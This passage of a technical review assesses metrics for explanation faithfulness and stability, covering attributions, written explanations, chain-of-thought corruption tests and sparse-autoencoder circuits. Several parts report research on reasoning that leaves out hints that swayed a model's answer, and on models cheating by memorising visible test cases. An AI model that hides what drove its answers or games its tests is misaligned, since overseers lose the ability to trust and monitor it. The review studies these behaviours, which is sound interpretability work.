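Yin and colleagues tried to construct such cases with a grammar parser. In the earlier example, "I saw a cat with a telescope", the phrase "with a telescope" belongs to "saw", but it would belong to "cat" if "a telescope" became "a tail". The final noun determines where the phrase belongs, so a parser should have to rely on that noun, and a faithful explanation should rank it highly. They took 100 sentences with this kind of ambiguity from a standard collection of parsed English.

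The plain gradient and VaPGD tended to rank the decisive noun near the top. They also had the best sensitivity scores, at 3.373 and 3.358, compared with 10.928 for random scores. On comprehensiveness they ranked in the middle, at 0.156 and 0.157, behind LIME at 0.195 and occlusion at 0.194. On this evidence, the sensitivity metric identified methods that find the important words.

The evidence depends on the parser using the decisive nouns, which Yin and colleagues call "proxy groundtruths". A parser could often guess correctly from the verb and preposition alone, because "of", for example, nearly always attaches to the noun before it. Yin and colleagues chose the nouns by asking what a competent reader would need, so a method that finds them is plausible, but it is faithful only if the parser works the same way.

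### Telling real explanations from random ones

Chan and colleagues used a much weaker assumption. An explanation computed from the model is very likely to be more faithful than random scores, which have nothing to do with the model. They define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $u$ scores better than $v$ on metric $F$. If the assumption has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong for a given pair, the error in the estimate is at most $\varepsilon$.

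For each of three text datasets and two models, they drew 8,000 pairs. Each pair had one explanation from LIME, word deletion, the gradient or integrated gradients, and one set of random scores for the same text. The models were BERT and a CNN, a simpler network that looks at a few neighbouring words at a time. The average results were:

| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
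| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with probability as words are deleted | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of top words deleted before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word flips the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are both accurate and take little compute. Yet even these two metrics are wrong about one time in four on what should be an easy comparison, where random guessing would be wrong half the time.

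The 8% in the last row is low mostly because ties count as failures. Deleting one word rarely flips a label, so both explanations in a pair usually score 0. The other metrics, by contrast, sometimes rank the two explanations in the wrong order.

The test also has some of the circularity that Ju and colleagues describe. LIME and word deletion both work by removing words, so their explanations should be especially easy to tell from random ones using removal-based metrics. If some of the real explanations are hardly better than random, no metric could reach 100%. On the news articles, for example, Yin and colleagues found a comprehensiveness of 0.081 for the gradient multiplied by the input on BERT, compared with 0.039 for random scores.

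Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, used the same test to support removing words only partially. Their metrics randomly set some of the values in each word's embedding to zero, with the share depending on the word's score. For comprehensiveness, a word with a score of 0.8 has about 80% of its embedding values set to zero. This raised average diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

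These values are much lower than Chan and colleagues', although both papers tested comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhao and Aletras used different explanation methods and some much longer texts. They also used versions of the metrics that replace any negative change in probability with zero, which can create ties. If there were no ties, a diagnosticity of 0.529 would be little better than a coin toss. Whatever caused the gap between the papers, a diagnosticity score applies only to the combination of metric, explanation methods and data tested.

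Neither paper tested sensitivity or stability metrics, although Zhao and Aletras discuss both. Yin and colleagues' results allow a rough version of such a test, because they included random scores. Each of the eight methods had better average sensitivity and stability than random scores in all six combinations of model and dataset. On comprehensiveness, the methods did better than random scores in 47 of the 48 comparisons. But these averages over 200 examples don't show the errors on individual inputs that diagnosticity counts.

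Beating random scores on a stability metric proves very little, because random scores are redrawn for every input. Any stable explanation will beat them, even one that ignores the model. A useful test of a stability metric would need an explanation that is stable but unfaithful.

Checking a metric against a model simple enough to interpret directly is a stronger test than checking it against random scores. Chan and colleagues propose using simple models this way in future work, and Ge and colleagues had already checked their counterfactual score with logistic regression.

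### Explanations degraded by known amounts

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, tested whether metrics can make finer distinctions. They added noise to an explanation from an established method at six levels, ranging from 0% to 100% on most datasets. More noise should make an explanation less faithful, so the correct ranking of the six versions is known in advance. A metric passes if it puts them in that order.

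They compared four removal-based metrics. Ordinary fidelity removes the top-ranked features and checks whether the prediction is still correct. ROAR also retrains the model on the damaged inputs. R-Fidelity removes only a random part of the top-ranked features, to keep the input closer to normal. Their own metric, F-Fidelity, does the same but first trains the model further on inputs with random parts missing, and it never removes more of an input than that training did. The results for images are Spearman correlations with the correct order, with the signs reversed so that 1 is perfect and −1 is exactly backwards:

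| Dataset and original explanation | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary fidelity and ROAR gave better scores to the noisier explanations, probably because Grad-CAM highlights one compact area and noise scatters the highlighted pixels across the image. Removing scattered pixels damages the whole image, so accuracy falls further even though the pixels were chosen badly. Retraining did not fix the problem, which is serious for ROAR because Hooker and colleagues designed it to deal with unfamiliar inputs.

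When the metrics instead kept the top-ranked features and removed the rest, all four put the images in the correct order. On film-review sentences, ordinary fidelity also gave a perfect order. Whether removal works therefore depends on the type of data and on which features the test removes.

Noise makes an explanation worse only if the original was good. If Grad-CAM's map of a particular image were no better than random, adding noise would not make it worse, so there would be no correct order to recover. The test also compares an explanation only with noisy copies of itself, but users need to choose between methods such as LIME and integrated gradients, which fail in different ways.

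Zheng and colleagues did not test sensitivity or stability. The nearest equivalent to their test for sensitivity is Yin and colleagues' word-replacement experiment, described earlier. Scores on both sensitivity and comprehensiveness got steadily worse as random words replaced the top-ranked ones, so both metrics pass this simple version of the test.

The effect of noise on a stability metric would depend on how the researchers added it. The distance between the explanations of two neighbouring inputs would grow if they drew new noise for each explanation, but it would not change if they added the same noise to both, however bad the explanations became. A max-sensitivity score can therefore detect only errors that differ from one input to the next.

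### Tests of the stability metrics themselves

Max-sensitivity is still routinely used. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) both include it and its average version. Other researchers have tested whether it behaves as it should.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that nobody can check directly whether a metric is valid, because that would require the correct explanations. What an evaluator can check is whether the metric is reliable. Their framework, MetaQuantus, alters either the input image or the model's weights. A minor alteration leaves the predicted label unchanged, and a disruptive one changes it. The framework then combines four results, each between 0 and 1:

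- After a minor alteration, the metric's scores should have a similar distribution.
- After a disruptive alteration, they should have a different one.
- After a minor alteration, the metric should rank the explanation methods in the same order.
- After a disruptive alteration, the scores should be worse.

The metric's overall score is the average of the four. On ImageNet, max-sensitivity scored 0.610 and the local Lipschitz estimate 0.615. Pixel-flipping, a removal test, scored highest of the ten metrics, at 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the scores of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them, scored lowest, at 0.480.

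Two useless metrics provide a baseline for these figures. A metric that gave every explanation the same score would perfectly meet the two requirements for minor alterations and fail the other two, for an overall score of 0.5. One that gave a random score each time would get about 0.46, because with three explanation methods, each keeps its place in the order by chance a third of the time. Faithfulness correlation kept the order 34% and 33% of the time in the two versions of the test, so on ImageNet it was practically indistinguishable from random scoring. The two stability metrics were only slightly better.

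The average also obscures one version of the test in which max-sensitivity scored a perfect 1.000 for changing after a disruptive alteration, but only 0.023 for getting worse. The explanations therefore nearly always looked more stable after the disruption, when they should have looked less stable.

This may be a problem with the requirement rather than the metric. A network with scrambled weights makes useless predictions, but its gradients may still vary smoothly from one input to the next. Explanations of such a network can therefore be stable, and a low max-sensitivity score would be correct. Hedström and colleagues warn that reliability does not imply validity, but it is also unclear whether a reliable stability metric should meet this requirement.

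*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) uses two cases where the correct score should be known. In the first, all the explanations are perfect by construction, so a stability metric should give 0. Both max-sensitivity and its average version gave 0. In the second, the explanations and the model's outputs are both random, so the score should be 1, but max-sensitivity gave 0.011 and the average version gave 0.010. Taken at face value, these results mean that the metrics cannot distinguish random explanations from almost perfectly stable ones.

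The units may be part of the reason. Max-sensitivity isn't capped at 1. Two unrelated explanations of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, but some versions of the metric, including the one Hedström and colleagues used, divide this distance by the length of the input. For an image of length 128, the result is 0.011. A score this low could still be useful for comparing methods on the same images, as long as stable methods score even lower.

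*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) applied the same two tests to more stability metrics. Only the local Lipschitz estimate passed both, so the paper uses it as its main stability measure. In MetaQuantus, by contrast, the two metrics scored almost the same. The Lipschitz estimate divides by the small distance between the inputs, which makes its values much larger, so the scale of those values could also explain its success on random explanations.

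The Lipschitz estimate passes both tests but can still miss unfaithful explanations. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, included an explanation that is wrong by design. Whatever the model does, it gives the same high score to every part of the image except the top-left corner. Its Lipschitz estimate was 0, the best possible. A map that always highlights the centre also got 0. By one of the two measures of plausibility, the centre map matched records of where people looked better than five of the seven real methods did.

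To penalise such explanations, they propose treating the scores as the slopes of a small linear model around each input:

$$E_x(x') = f(x) + \Phi(x) \cdot (x' - x)$$

Local surrogate stability builds a surrogate model at each of two neighbouring inputs and compares the two models' predictions at the midpoint. It divides the difference between the predictions by the distance between the inputs and takes the largest value found. The map with the blank corner scored 3.70, worse than any real method.

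In the max model from the previous section, the gradient's Lipschitz ratio between $(3.0, 2.9)$ and $(2.9, 3.0)$ was 10, although both explanations were correct. On the new measure this pair scores 0, because both linear models predict the true output, 2.95, at the midpoint. However, the constant explanation $(0.5, 0.5)$ also scores 0 for this pair, because both of its linear models predict the same wrong value there, 3.0. Other pairs of inputs would reveal the error, but the measure tests whether explanations are consistent, not whether they are correct.

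Xu-Darme and colleagues also compared stability with six measures of correctness, using seven explanation methods on 50 photographs. The Lipschitz estimate had an average correlation of 0.49 with these measures, but the average conceals a wide spread:

| Measure of correctness | Correlation with the Lipschitz estimate | Correlation with the new measure |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the linear model nearby | 0.82 | 1.00 |
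| The same, relative to the change in output | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Average gain in confidence with unimportant pixels masked | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Share of images whose confidence rises with those pixels masked | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Average drop in confidence with those pixels masked | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Deletion of important pixels | 0.04 | 0.43 |

The perfect correlations in the last column arise partly because the new measure and the first two measures of correctness all use the same linear model. That model also treats every score as a slope, which favors gradient methods over others.

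In the middle column, the two measures that correlate well with stability use tiny changes, about as large as turning one pixel from white to black. The deletion test, which doesn't correlate well with stability, replaces up to half the pixels and moves the image at least about 100 times as far. With only seven methods, the exact correlations are uncertain, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that an explanation can be accurate for small changes and inaccurate for large ones. A good stability score therefore gives some information about how the model responds to tiny changes in an input, but almost none about how it responds when the highlighted features are removed.

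## Do the tests carry over to language models' written explanations and internal features?

The tests carry over only partly. A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, and researchers can also search inside the model for the features and connections behind the answer. Evaluators can still change something and observe the effect, as they do with attributions. But written explanations usually have no scores to compare, so the tests check something cruder, such as whether the explanation mentions a certain word. When researchers know which of two explanations is more faithful, most of these tests pick it out little better than chance. Researchers can compare internal features directly, and many of these features change when the analysis is repeated with a different random seed.

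### Editing the input

A written explanation doesn't rank the input's words, and it may appeal to facts that are not in the input. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) therefore insert words into the input and check whether the explanation mentions them. In one example, the model reads that a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and has to say whether this supports or contradicts the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answers "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. When the researchers insert "blue" before "suit", the answer changes to "contradiction". The new answer is reasonable, since the man's suit is black, but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", fails the test because it doesn't mention the colour.

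Atanasova and colleagues got insertions from a second model trained to suggest them and from random choices of adjectives and adverbs. Each source supplied four candidates at each of four positions. In one set-up with sentence pairs like these, an insertion changed the prediction for 67.3% of inputs, and for 55.0% of those the explanation didn't mention the inserted words, so the failure rate was 37.0% of all inputs. Across three datasets and four ways of training the model, this rate ranged from 31% to 59%.

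A failure means that the explanation left out an inserted word that changed the model's answer. This is usually a real fault, but Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that the word might only shift the model's focus to another part of the input, which the explanation could then describe correctly. They expect such cases to be rare but did not check. A pass is weaker evidence, because the explanation may mention the word and still misdescribe its role. As with max-sensitivity, a longer search can worsen the result but cannot improve it.

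The same paper includes a test similar to sufficiency. It builds a new input from the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. In one task, the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense. When the researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation, between 23% and 40% of explanations failed the test.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a model can pass the insertion test every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation. The test also treats a rise in a label's probability from 49% to 51% as important, because the prediction flips, but ignores a rise from 1% to 49%. Their version measures the size of the shift with the total variation distance:

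$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for each label before and after the insertion. With two labels, the shifts above are 0.02 and 0.48. The score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, so a model scores well only if it mentions influential words more often than unimportant ones. In one example, the model had to judge whether some horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the probabilities by 0.7, and the explanation mentioned "joyous".

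The two tests can give opposite results. These are the scores for Llama 2 70B when it explained its answers afterwards:

| Task | Influential insertions left out (low is good) | Correlation (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions with five options | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which of two sentences violates common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

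Explanations for the five-option questions score best on the original test but worst on the new one. Siegel and colleagues suggest that these explanations repeat large parts of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words affected the model's prediction. The model may have copied this pattern from the prompt, which contained 20 examples with human-written explanations.

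The highest possible correlation varies between datasets. Because an explanation either mentions a word or doesn't, the correlation can reach 1 only if the shifts take just two values. If the shifts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it could reach at most 0.87. The test also doesn't check whether the explanation makes sense. Siegel and colleagues note that an illogical explanation would score well if it mentioned the right words.

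*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this idea as a training target. The model earns a reward when its explanation mentions the inserted text if and only if that text changes its decision. Training on the test makes it less useful as independent evidence, because the model can learn to mention the right words without otherwise improving its explanations.

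A model can also propose the edits itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for small changes to the input that would flip their own predictions. Larger models succeeded much more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and flip rate. A flip confirms that the edit works, which helps someone who wants a different outcome. But as with Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's editor, the flip may be due more to the new words than to the ones they replaced.

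Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that many faithfulness tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Their proposed method, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to score how much each input word contributes to the answer and how much it contributes to the written explanation, then compares the two sets of scores.

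### Corrupting the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. An evaluator can then alter the reasoning itself and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried four alterations on a model with 175 billion parameters:

- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer.
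- Adding Mistakes puts an error into one sentence and has the model continue from there.
- Filler Tokens replaces the reasoning with rows of dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the beginning and has the model continue. Here the answer should stay the same, since a change could mean that the original wording carried hidden information.

One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer therefore depended on the written steps.

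Lanham and colleagues summarised each test as an area over the curve, which is 0 if the answer never changes, wherever the cut or the mistake falls. These are results for four of the eight tasks:

| Task | Early Answering | Adding Mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
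| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning can affect a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On the logic questions, the answer often depended on the reasoning, but reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. Filler tokens did not improve accuracy on any task, so the extra computing time alone does not explain why reasoning helps.

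If the answer changes, the model was using the text, but the text may still leave out something important, such as a hint in the question that shaped both the reasoning and the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the text, though the text may still be accurate. Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning written after the conclusion was settled can still be faithful. On the easy science questions, the model was right 96% of the time without any reasoning, so a low score was almost inevitable however well the text described the facts the model relied on. The same problem affects their finding that larger models reason less faithfully on most tasks, because larger models can answer more questions without written reasoning, which lowers their scores even if their reasoning is just as accurate.

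*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found this problem by comparing a metric based on removing steps with human labels. A working metric should usually score a randomly chosen faithful example higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, but this metric did so only 34.9% of the time. Correct answers with faithful reasoning had the lowest average score, 0.230, while correct answers with reasoning invented afterwards averaged 0.405. The paper suggests that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. Human labels are weak evidence of faithfulness, but the paper also found that unfaithful examples tended to score higher when the labels came from interventions.

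*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) presents a scoring system for medical explanations that includes a test called counterfactual stability. A larger model rewrites an explanation so that it supports the opposite answer, and the original model then answers again with the rewritten text in its prompt. The original model scores +1 if it switches to the opposite answer, 0 if it gives no meaningful response and −1 if it keeps its answer. The average score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

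Despite its name, this score rises when a model changes its answer. On a set of biomedical research questions, Gemma scored 0.819 and Llama 3 scored 0.656. A model that gave up a correct diagnosis whenever it read a bad argument would score a perfect 1. If the rescaling maps −1 to 0 and +1 to 1, a model that never gave a meaningful response would score 0.5, higher than the 0.400 for Biomistral, a model trained on medical text. The test measures how readily a model follows an explanation in its prompt, and provides little evidence of whether the explanation it originally wrote was accurate.

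*LExT* also has a measure closer to the usual meaning of stability. It calculates how similar each repeated explanation is to an expert's, then subtracts the variance of those similarities from 1. All six models scored at least 0.964 on both datasets, largely because numbers between 0 and 1 have small variances. In one published example, the similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.32 by the fifth run, when the model produced nonsense. If the other three runs had also scored 0.87, the stability score would still be about 0.95. The measure also doesn't detect differences between runs when the explanations are equally similar to the expert's.

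### Tests on explanations of known faithfulness

The usual way to check an attribution metric, comparing real explanations with random scores, doesn't suit written explanations, because random words are not an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead give a model new facts. For example, one version of the model learns that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer "no", but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. The researchers wrote most of these explanations in advance, so that each would clearly state the changed fact.

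They built such pairs for four tasks:

- Fact checking uses questions like the one about Rihanna.
- The analogy task asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". One version knows both cities as capitals, while the other knows only that they are cities in those countries.
- Object counting asks, for example, how many of a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit are fruits. The answer is still two if the model learns that the countertop is a fruit and the grape is furniture.
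- Multi-step questions change one fact in a chain without changing the final answer.

The score is again diagnosticity, and a random metric would get 0.5. The table gives the result for Qwen 2.5 7B first and Gemma 2 9B second:

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
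| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| Early Answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
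| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

(Simulatability is how much an explanation helps a second model predict the answer.)

Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, beating chance by a statistically significant margin in five of its eight results. No metric did so on the multi-step questions, but that test had only 200 examples.

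The scores near zero are misleading because ties count as failures, as in Chan and colleagues' test, and metrics that only give a yes or no produce many ties. Filler Tokens scored 0.008 on fact checking with Qwen when it measured whether the answer changed, but 0.824 when it measured how far the probability moved. Counterfactual edits probably tie almost every time because neither prepared explanation contains the random inserted word, so their near-zero scores don't show that they are worse than chance.

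Filler Tokens' high score of 0.824 also depends on how the test was set up. Zaman and Srivastava got it by putting the new facts in the model's prompt. When they changed the model's weights instead, Filler Tokens fell to 0.459 and Early Answering fell from 0.752 to 0.484. When the facts were in the prompt but the model wrote its own explanations, Filler Tokens scored 0.475 and Early Answering 0.504. *CASE* (2026), a method for training more faithful reasoning, relies on these two metrics and cites the same study, perhaps in a revised version, as evidence that they are among the most reliable. The results above support that claim only for Qwen on fact checking.

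The known answers are correct only if the model uses the new facts. The researchers checked this by testing whether the model predicted the text of the faithful explanation better than that of the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact checking, but less than half the time on analogies. CC-SHAP's extreme scores on analogies, from 0.318 to 0.939, are therefore weak evidence about CC-SHAP. When the new fact is in the prompt, even a good result on this check is weak evidence that the model uses the fact, because a model will predict a repeated statement well whether or not it uses the statement to answer.

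The metrics did not consistently improve with larger models. With Qwen 2.5 72B, Paraphrasing reached 0.936 on object counting, but Filler Tokens fell to 0.084, so it nearly always scored the unfaithful explanation higher. Both results could arise if the model's probability changes more when the researchers alter an explanation that contradicts the supplied facts. Paraphrasing gives a high score when the probability hardly changes, while Filler Tokens gives a high score when it changes a lot, so Paraphrasing would favor the faithful explanation and Filler Tokens the unfaithful one.

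In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the metrics relate by training models to improve on one and measuring the others. Training on one of the four corruption tests improved another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. About 36 would improve if improvements and declines were equally likely. They also trained models on an unlearning test, which makes a model forget the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. This improved the other kinds of metric in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Sun and colleagues conclude that the corruption tests measure related but distinct properties, so a gain on one is not evidence of a general gain in faithfulness.

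### Tracing information from the question to the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask how information gets from the prompt $P$ to the answer $A$. In faithful reasoning it should pass through the chain of thought $C$, without a shortcut from the prompt. They measure this in three ways, using entropy, removal and gradients:

$$\text{Entropy} = H_q(A \mid C)$$

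$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\ \|\ p(A \mid P)\big)$$

$$\text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

The entropy is a separate model's uncertainty about the answer after it has read only the reasoning, so low values are good. KL-Nec measures how much the model's answer probabilities change when its access to its own reasoning is blocked. It resembles comprehensiveness, and a high value should be good. For Grad-Nec and Grad-DE, the researchers add up the sizes of the answer's gradient at each word or word fragment, separately for the prompt ($G_P$), the reasoning ($G_C$) and the answer ($G_A$). Grad-Nec is the reasoning's share of the total, and a high value is good. Grad-DE is the prompt's share, and a low value is good.

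Jia and colleagues tested the metrics by comparing Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on difficult science questions. They added a hint to each question and kept only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for DeepSeek, so the researchers expected a good metric to rate Qwen as more faithful.

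The entropy and gradient metrics showed a significant difference in the right direction. KL-Nec also showed a significant difference, but in the wrong direction, because removing the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and should not be used alone. The reversal resembles the one in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* and may have a similar cause. If a model can get the same answer from the prompt, which here includes the hint, blocking its reasoning will have little effect.

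This is a single comparison between two models, so a meaningless metric would have a 50% chance of getting the order right. The significance tests show that the models differ on each metric, but the difference could come from something other than faithfulness, such as the length of the reasoning. If every word has the same gradient, a 200-word prompt with 800 words of reasoning gives a Grad-Nec of about 0.8, while the same prompt with 1,800 words of reasoning gives about 0.9. The two gradient metrics also aren't independent evidence, because they and the answer's own share add up to 1. The entropy has a different weakness, because it will be low for any reasoning that ends by stating the answer.

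The expected order is also open to question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful, because a short text can't list every influence on an answer. They gave three small models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted it at least 80% of the time. Yet in many settings, more than 20% of the reasoning that omitted the hint passed the Filler Tokens test, and for one model, at least half of the testable cases passed the unlearning test.

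They also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma but below 50% for the two Llama models. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the reasoning is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance over 16 attempts would be 89%, and a user normally sees only one attempt. Repeated sampling made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or was given as black squares beside an answer.

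The information-flow metrics have therefore had some success in identifying models that disclose a hint, which helps anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning. Jia and colleagues' training experiments support this narrower reading. When models learned to cheat on a task by memorising the visible test cases, the training methods that made them reveal the cheating more often also tended to improve their scores on the entropy and gradient metrics.

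### Features and circuits inside the model

Some researchers look for explanations in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, rather than in the explanations it writes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern.

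Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. They also found that different seeds produced different features in several layers of three language models. An older design that penalises large activations was more stable across seeds than the newer TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

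Because the language model and the data stayed the same, the instability must come from the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the autoencoder's features are a useful way to break down the activations, but not a complete list of the features the language model uses.

The 30% figure counts every feature equally, although some matter much more than others. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

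As a group, the unstable features covered similar regions of the activation space from one seed to the next, so they were not just noise. Suppose the model stores information in a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with arrows pointing north and east, and another with arrows pointing north-east and south-east. Both sets describe the same plane, although they have no arrow in common. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with synthetic data in which they knew the true features. Comparing individual features can therefore make two autoencoders look more different than they are.

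A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. To find one, researchers usually score each connection by its effect on the output and keep the highest-scoring ones, so a circuit is much like an attribution whose features are connections. To test stability, they usually find the circuit again on different examples and compute the Jaccard overlap between the two circuits.

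*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeated the circuit search on resampled data and on paraphrased prompts. Bootstrap resampling, which draws new datasets from the original examples with some repeated and others left out, produced less stable circuits than paraphrasing. Those circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour worst. Stability was lower in larger models. The paper does not establish the cause. Several circuits may satisfy the scoring rule equally well, or a few connections near the cut-off may be included in some runs and not others.

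*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) comes closer to separating instability caused by the method from instability caused by the model. For each of three tasks, it drew four sets of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four small language models. A modified search method, CEAP, found more stable circuits than EAP-IG, which scores connections with integrated gradients, and the circuits were about equally faithful. Since only the method had changed, at least part of the original instability came from the method. But the paper also found that prompts with different templates activate different circuits, and this variation comes from the model. Mixing templates in one dataset would make the two effects hard to tell apart.

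That second kind of change can be informative. Alan Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, argues that a strong model should apply the same procedure to short and long inputs. A model that learns a separate procedure for each length will eventually run out of capacity and fail on longer inputs. A circuit that changes with input length is therefore a sign that the model may fail in this way. Similarly, an attribution may change because the model's reasoning has changed. A method designed to return the same circuit for every length would hide the model's problem.

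How much an unstable circuit matters also depends on its use. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits of sparse autoencoder features to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It found the circuits twice in Gemma 2 2B, with different random draws of examples:

| Measure of agreement | Toxic text | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of connections (Jaccard) | 0.765 | 0.579 |
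| Overlap of features (Jaccard) | 0.861 | 0.622 |
| Similarity of steering vectors (cosine) | 0.898 | 0.969 |

For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a Jaccard overlap of 0.579 means that two circuits of equal size share about 73% of their connections. Yet the steering vectors were almost identical and reduced the behaviour by nearly the same amount each time. *CircuitSteer* attributes this to averaging, since each vector combines many features and hardly depends on any one connection. Either circuit could be used to reduce sycophancy, but someone who wants to know which connections produce it would get a partly different answer from each.
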